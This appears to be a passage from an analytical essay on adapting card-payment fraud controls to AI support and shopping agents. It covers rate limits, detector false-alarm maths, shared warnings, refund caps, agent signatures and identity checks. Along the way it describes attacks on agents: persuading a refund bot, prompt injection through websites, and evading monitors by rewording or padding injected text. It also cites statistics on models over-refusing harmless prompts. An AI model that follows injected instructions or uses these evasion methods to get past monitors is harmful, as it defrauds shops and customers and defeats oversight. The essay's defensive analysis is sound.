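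Companies choose when to publish reports of distillation and what to count in them. Anthropic counts exchanges and accounts but does not say how many customers it banned by mistake. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' accusations show how common distillation is across China's AI industry. An increase in reported exchanges could mean more copying, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

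Nearly all these accounts omit failed attempts, and no public dataset appears to give the number of attempts per success against deployed AI agents. The number of successes alone is a poor guide to the kind of weakness involved. For example, 20,225 takeovers could result from the same number of attempts, all successful, or from about four million attempts with a 0.5% success rate. The first case needs an authorisation check, while limits on attempts might stop most of the damage in the second.

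Meta explained in its letter which kind of flaw it had, but its records could reveal more. Its count leaves out accounts with two-factor authentication, although Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that attackers could request password resets for those accounts too. If Meta published the number of those resets, outsiders could see how often two-factor authentication stopped an attacker who had already got past the assistant.

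Card networks can count failures more easily than companies that deploy AI agents, because a declined payment leaves a standard record. A failed attempt on an AI agent may look like any other conversation, and someone has to decide whether the customer was lying, confused or asking for an exception. If a company counts only the attempts it recognises as attacks, it will miss the subtle ones, which may be the most likely to succeed.

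## Which payment controls carry over to conversational agents

Failed attempts are harder to recognise in a conversation than in card payments, so controls that depend on counting them are weaker for a support agent. Controls on refunds carry over much better, because the money still has to pass through ordinary payment software.

| Control | In card payments | In a support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Counts on several identifiers | Card, address, device | Account, order, device, card receiving the refund, similar messages |
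| Shared monitoring | The network sees payments at every merchant | The model's developer sees traffic from many shops |
| Refusals that reveal little | A decline that doesn't name the wrong field | A refusal that doesn't name what looked suspicious |
| Extra confirmation | 3D Secure | Staff or the customer approve an action first |
| Caps on value | Spending limits | A largest automatic refund, and a daily total |
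| Delay and reversal | Disputes | Refunds wait two days, and the shop can cancel them |
| Charges for poor monitoring | Fees on the merchant's bank | Loss of access to the model, or liability for losses |

### Counting attempts

Counting attempts works best on an identifier that is hard to replace, which for refunds is the order. Suppose the shop's software requires an order number before the agent can discuss a refund, and allows three requests per order. If the agent grants one in 200 improper requests, a dishonest customer who makes all three has a 1.5% chance of success, for an expected gain of about $1.20 on an $80 order. To get 100 improper refunds, an attacker would need about 6,700 past orders. Cheap orders wouldn't help much, because a refund on a $5 order is worth only $5. An attacker would do better to take over real customers' accounts.

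Software outside the model has to count the attempts, because an attacker could persuade the agent to ignore a limit it enforces itself. *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, recommends limits per account, device, credential, payment method and provider of shopping agents. As with cards, each added limit also blocks some honest people, such as a family sharing one tablet.

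OpenAI already counts requests from companies that build on its models, but only suspicious ones. If a company's traffic repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold, OpenAI sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the whole company. A company can avoid this by attaching a stable identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can block individual users instead. These checks cover dangerous topics such as biology and cybersecurity, so they wouldn't stop refund fraud.

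Counting dangerous requests has two weaknesses. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests a session identifier, which an attacker can presumably replace by opening a new session. And if a shop sends no identifiers, an attacker could send dangerous requests through its chatbot until OpenAI cut off the shop's access. Attackers can similarly lock customers out of their bank accounts by deliberately entering wrong passwords.

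Counting similar messages across accounts has no close equivalent in card payments. A correct guess in a card attack gives access to only one card, while a message that works on an agent may succeed at every shop that runs the same agent. Attackers can respond by having a model reword the message, which delayed detection in the tests of clustering monitors.

Honest customers send similar messages too, for example when a courier loses a van full of parcels or a consumer website publishes a template complaint. When a cluster of similar messages grows, a shop could therefore check whether its agent has been granting unusual refunds, and block the messages only if it has.

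### Telling attackers from customers who try again

A wrong card security code is an error no matter who enters it, but the same behaviour in conversation can be innocent or hostile. *RAW* (2026), a study of real chat logs, found a user who sent the same yes-or-no question twice in one month. The model refused it once and answered it once, and the user gave up after the refusal but carried on after the answer. Another user did the same with a well-known jailbreak. In the group of conversations containing that jailbreak, 455 of 739 matched pairs of prompts were nearly identical. A rule that counts repeats after a refusal would treat these two users alike.

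Honest users have reason to try again, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests. The models tested in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in *XSTest*, an older set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% of those in *FalseReject*, a newer and harder set. Developers may have learned to handle the older prompts without solving the wider problem of models refusing harmless requests.

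Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, list repeated attempts to get round refusals among the signs of misuse that an application should monitor. They don't test how many honest users this monitoring would flag. Repeated attempts are probably more informative if the monitor also checks what changed between them. A customer who adds a photograph of a damaged parcel has supplied evidence, unlike one who tells a new story each time.

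Detectors can make fewer mistakes when they read the whole conversation. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector that flags a conversation if any message looks harmful. When it judged each message alone, it wrongly flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. When it also read the user's earlier messages, those rates fell to 22% and 4.2%. A false-alarm rate of 22% is still too high for a shop to turn away every customer the detector flags.

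### When attacks are rare

Even much better detectors produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then raises 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. At two minutes per flag, staff would need about 336 hours to review them all.

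In general, if a share π of conversations is hostile, and the detector flags a share t of those and a share f of harmless ones, the share of flags that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, the harmless conversations dominate the result, however good t is. Security researchers have long known this, and *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising it for computer networks as the base-rate fallacy.

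Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how the rarity of attacks affects detectors that look for prompt injection in the record of an agent's tool calls. One detector ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones 88% of the time, but with 2% of sessions hijacked, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, it would raise about 250. This problem hardly showed in the 11 published evaluations they checked, because attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

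Anomaly detection also raises too many false alarms. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a simple anomaly detector caught 89% of cases in a standard set of insider-threat records but raised 291 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in 200 was correct.

A service can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags on the same account. Say it requires three flags in ten conversations. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of a flag, the chance of exactly three is

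120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.011%,

where 120 is the number of ways to choose three conversations from ten. Adding the small chance of more than three gives about one innocent account in 9,000.

Now let the million conversations come from 100,000 accounts with ten each, and let ten of these accounts be hostile in every conversation. The rule catches practically all ten attackers. The number of innocent accounts it flags depends heavily on how the errors fall:

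| Rule | How the detector errs on harmless conversations | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 1% for everyone | 9,600 | 0.1% |
| Three flags | 1% for everyone | 11 | 47% |
| Three flags | 3.6% for everyone | 460 | 2% |
| Three flags | 1% on average, but 30% for one user in 50 | 1,200 | 0.8% |

The third row is realistic because a detector's error rate depends on the users. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), several monitors set to flag 1% of one collection of ordinary chats flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. An error rate 3.6 times as high produces about 40 times as many wrongly flagged accounts, because an account is flagged only after three errors.

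The last row shows what happens when the errors aren't independent. A nurse may ask about fatal doses of common drugs every week, and a security researcher may ask about malware every day. Whatever makes the detector flag one of these conversations will probably make it flag the next. If each conversation has a 30% chance of being flagged, such a user has a 62% chance of getting at least three flags in ten conversations. Almost all the 1,200 innocent accounts in the table belong to these specialists, although the average error rate is still 1%.

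The 30% is an assumption, but Abbasi and colleagues found something similar. Their detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions chosen to look suspicious. OpenAI warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that its safeguards may flag legitimate security research. More flags of the same kind add little evidence against a user doing such research, so the service needs another kind, such as proof of the user's job.

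Attackers can also get around the three-flag rule. Someone who mixes two hostile conversations with eight harmless ones on each account has only about a 6% chance of triggering it, but needs more accounts.

For most shops, it makes sense to attach a mild consequence to each flag, such as delaying a refund by a day. Closing every flagged account would lose the shop 10,000 legitimate customers to stop 90 attacks, whereas a delay would only inconvenience them.

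### Sharing warnings between companies

Shared monitoring could be more useful for agents than for cards, because one warning about a successful attack message could protect every shop that runs the same agent. The model's developer is best placed to provide it because it sees requests from many shops, much as a card network sees payments from many merchants. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) argues that no single organisation can deal with criminals who use AI agents. Visa is working with banks, technology companies and police on ways to share intelligence and respond quickly. Hogan Lovells suggests emergency shut-offs that companies could activate and announce across the industry.

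The evidence favours sharing some things over others. Abbasi and colleagues trained five kinds of detector on one set of agent records and tested them on another. All five did about as well as chance, though similar detectors trained on the second set did much better. A detector trained on one shop's records may therefore be useless at another.

AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a more general method, carried over better. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. Without training on either set, it ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones 93% of the time on the second set. But with an open model as the judge, it would raise about nine false alerts for each true one if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

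Shops also have different rules, so a refund that is an error at one shop may be normal service at another. A shared list of "successful attacks" would therefore include some proper refunds. A false warning could lead many shops to refuse the same honest customer. Sharing conversations would spread personal information, though shops could limit this by removing names and order details and sharing only messages that led to a confirmed loss.

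An attacker would respond by rewording the message or switching to shops that use another developer's model. Those shops would need warnings from the second developer, and competing AI companies have less reason to share data than merchants on one card network do.

### Refusals that reveal little

A decline message that identifies which field was wrong helps a card tester. A support agent can avoid giving similar help by not explaining which details made a claim look suspicious. This slows an attacker who would otherwise correct one detail at a time, but simulated attackers in the decomposition study learned nearly everything they needed just from seeing whether the service allowed or blocked each request. An attacker can learn at least that much from a refund agent by seeing whether the money arrives.

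Refusing without an explanation can also make honest customers less satisfied. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of 18 answers from an AI system. They were less satisfied with refusals than with invented answers, even though they recognised the invented ones as less accurate. Explanations made refusals more acceptable only when refusals were rare. These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, so people may react differently to a refused refund. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users also rated unexplained refusals worse than explained ones.

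A shop can explain its published refund rules without describing its fraud checks. If a customer is two days past the refund deadline, the agent should say so, because the deadline is public and an honest customer can stop asking. If the claim looks suspicious because of the device or the wording, the agent can offer a staff review without saying why.

### Confirmation, caps and delay

Extra confirmation works only if it comes from the right source. 3D Secure checks that a shopper owns the card, but a dishonest customer asking for a refund usually owns the account and will confirm the request. The approval has to come from the shop's staff, or from software that compares the request with delivery records.

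Prompt injection is different because the hostile text arrives through an innocent customer's account. Counting attempts on that account, or closing it, would punish the victim. An operator can instead ask the customer to approve any transfer to a new recipient, and can count incidents by the website or sender that supplied the text. Attackers can change websites cheaply and may also try to hide the attack from detectors. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the injected text, one detector caught 3% of attacks, down from 77%. They did not test whether the longer text would still fool an agent.

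Companies are starting to build confirmation into agents that handle money. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a trial by Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent can request currency trades under a digitally signed mandate. Kinexys's agent checks each request against the mandate, then carries out the trade, refuses it or passes it to a person. OpenAI advises developers to use similar checks for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, and says an agent should do nothing if the review system is unavailable. Neither source reports how many attacks such checks stop.

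Attackers can stay below the threshold for review, or send so many requests that tired staff approve them. Caps on value limit what either tactic can achieve. In the refund example with 10% detection and an $80 cap on automatic refunds, the attack loses money once an account costs more than $3.64. Lowering the cap to $20 reduces that break-even cost to 77 cents.

Attackers can get around a cap on each refund by requesting many small ones. Hogan Lovells warns that frequent small-value abuse can overwhelm fraud teams long before it appears as a large loss. A daily cap on the shop's total automatic refunds limits the combined loss. If the shop normally refunds $1,000 a day and sends staff any request that would take the day's total above $1,500, its agent cannot lose more than $1,500 a day, however many accounts the attacker has. The shop doesn't need to recognise hostile messages or work out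 which accounts belong to the same attacker. But an attacker can use up the day's allowance, leaving honest customers to wait for staff.

Delaying refunds works on the same principle. If every automatic refund waits two days, the shop has time to notice a sudden increase and cancel the improper ones. The attacker also has to wait two days to learn which messages worked, though someone with many accounts can test many messages at once. A delay does little good if nobody checks the refunds in the meantime, as Tesco Bank's 21 hours of inaction showed.

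OpenAI says that users who turn on its strictest account security and lose their sign-in methods must wait 48 hours to complete recovery. Meta's support assistant, by contrast, sent attackers a working reset link immediately. A delay gives the real owner a chance to object, but it would also frustrate the many people who are locked out of their own accounts.

A leak can't be reversed like a card payment, so a shop has to check a request for a customer's address before the agent answers, however inconvenient that is. When OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it similarly holds back the whole answer while it runs more checks, and the user sees none of it if it fails.

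### Making someone pay for poor monitoring

A shop that loses its own money on improper refunds has a reason to monitor its agent, but it has less reason when others bear the loss, for example when the agent leaks customers' data. Visa deals with a similar problem by charging acquirers for merchants with too much fraud. In AI, the closest equivalent to an acquirer is the developer, which can see an operator's traffic and cut it off. OpenAI already penalizes poor monitoring, since a company that doesn't identify its users may lose all access, but no published evidence shows whether this rule reduces attacks. The developer also earns money from every request, including hostile ones, so it may need its own incentive to stop attacks.

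Charging companies for each attack they detect would reward those that don't look for attacks. Visa avoids this problem by counting suspicious payments itself, from standard records. No outsider has such records for AI agents, so requiring companies to compensate the people harmed is probably more practical, because the requirement applies even if the company didn't notice the attack. Since 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse victims of many scams, even if the victim approved the payment, which gives the firms a direct reason to prevent scams.

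Compensation invites false claims. Visa promises that cardholders won't pay for unauthorised charges, but it is harder to say what a customer authorised when an agent did the shopping. Hogan Lovells expects some people to say that their agent bought something they never asked for. A payment firm without evidence to the contrary may have to refund them even if the goods arrived. But a customer the firm suspects may be telling the truth, because a malicious website could have fooled the agent.

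### Identifying honest software agents

Fraud systems treat fast, automated shopping as a warning sign, but legitimate shopping agents behave the same way. Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub gave Daly the example of a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with no sign of a person using the website, which looks like an attack but is normal for an agent. According to Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*, AI-driven traffic to US retail websites had grown by more than 4,700% in a year. Visa also reported in November 2025 that payments started by malicious bots had risen 25% over six months.

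The card networks' answer is to let honest agents identify themselves. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how this works:

1. The agent adds a digital signature to its request, using a secret key that only it should have.
2. The merchant reconstructs the signed text from the request it received.
3. The merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from that agent and that nobody altered it on the way.

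Mastercard's framework also registers and authenticates agents before they can make a purchase, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). A merchant can then set limits for each agent provider and allow known agents to act quickly without relaxing its rules for all automated traffic.

A signature identifies the agent but doesn't show what its user wanted. Mastercard and Google therefore developed Verifiable Intent, which *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. The record links the cardholder, the instructions and the purchase, so a bank can check a claim that the agent exceeded its instructions. Each party sees only the details it needs. If an agent acts without a person present, the merchant can decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

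With separate schemes, merchants and agent developers would have to support several systems. In September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International began work on a common framework to recognise each other's trusted agents, as The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports. Each company will keep its own approval and risk checks. In November, Daly reported a live pilot in which agents use Visa's protocol to pay invoices that a buyer has already approved. That is much simpler than letting an agent choose a supplier and negotiate the price. Brodsky expects human approval to remain necessary until payment and anti-fraud systems widely support agent identification.

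These schemes should reduce false positives among honest agents, but they do less to stop attackers. An agent that has followed hidden instructions still signs its requests correctly. Its record of the user's instructions may help if the purchase clearly breaks them, but an honest agent told to "buy the cheapest pair in my size" could buy from a fake shop without breaking them. Criminals can also try to register their own agents, or make their software imitate a person using a browser. Hogan Lovells expects such imitation as soon as merchants start treating agents differently from people, and advises merchants not to rely too heavily on telling the two apart.

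### Identity checks, privacy and access

AI companies also ask some users to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes requiring a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, for certain capabilities. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security professionals models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. Its checks on individuals include a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Applicants also need a paid plan and a physical security key. The key makes an approved account harder to steal.

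Approved-access programmes can help people who are repeatedly flagged by mistake. A security researcher with approved access no longer has to look like an ordinary user to avoid being flagged. A nurse could benefit too if a service accepted proof of profession. Identity checks also make it harder to replace a blocked account, though an attacker can still pay someone to pass the check.

The privacy objection is that a company could link a person's passport to everything they have asked. TechRadar reported that when Anthropic announced its checks, some users worried about how it would store and use their data. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the images, and that nobody uses them for training or marketing. Anthropic can still view the records through Persona when needed, such as for an appeal, and may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. Users therefore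 have to trust both companies and the legal system where they operate.

Operators can share less about their users. OpenAI asks them to send a hash of each user's name or email address, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. A plain hash hides the address from a casual reader, but anyone with a list of addresses can hash those too and look for matches. The credentials that Sun and colleagues suggest don't reveal a user's name and would protect privacy better if services and users adopted them.

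Anonymity matters most to people who could suffer if others learned what they asked, such as someone asking about an abusive partner or an employer's crimes. They may stop asking if a service demands a passport. A service can partly avoid this by allowing anonymous questions and checking identity only for risky actions. A shop rarely needs a passport to give a refund, because it can check the order and return the money to the card used to pay.

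Some legitimate users can't pass the checks. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs or photocopies, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a self-described security researcher at a large company reports passing the ID check but not getting access under the programme's earlier form. Support staff couldn't escalate the case. Anthropic had immediately approved the same person for a similar programme. One post can't show how common this is, but OpenAI says its support staff can't override a denial or explain the checks behind it. Withholding the explanation may help keep impostors out, but it also means honest applicants don't know what to correct.

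OpenAI answers the access objection by saying that people without approval can still use ChatGPT with its ordinary safeguards. This limits the harm of a wrong decision if ordinary access is enough for their work. A wrongly blocked user of another company's product may be worse off, because OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. A company that uses identity to exclude people needs a working appeals process as well as an accurate check, especially since its own systems can fail. OpenAI has admitted that a fault in Daybreak's verification process led it to remove access from the affected accounts and ask some users to apply again.
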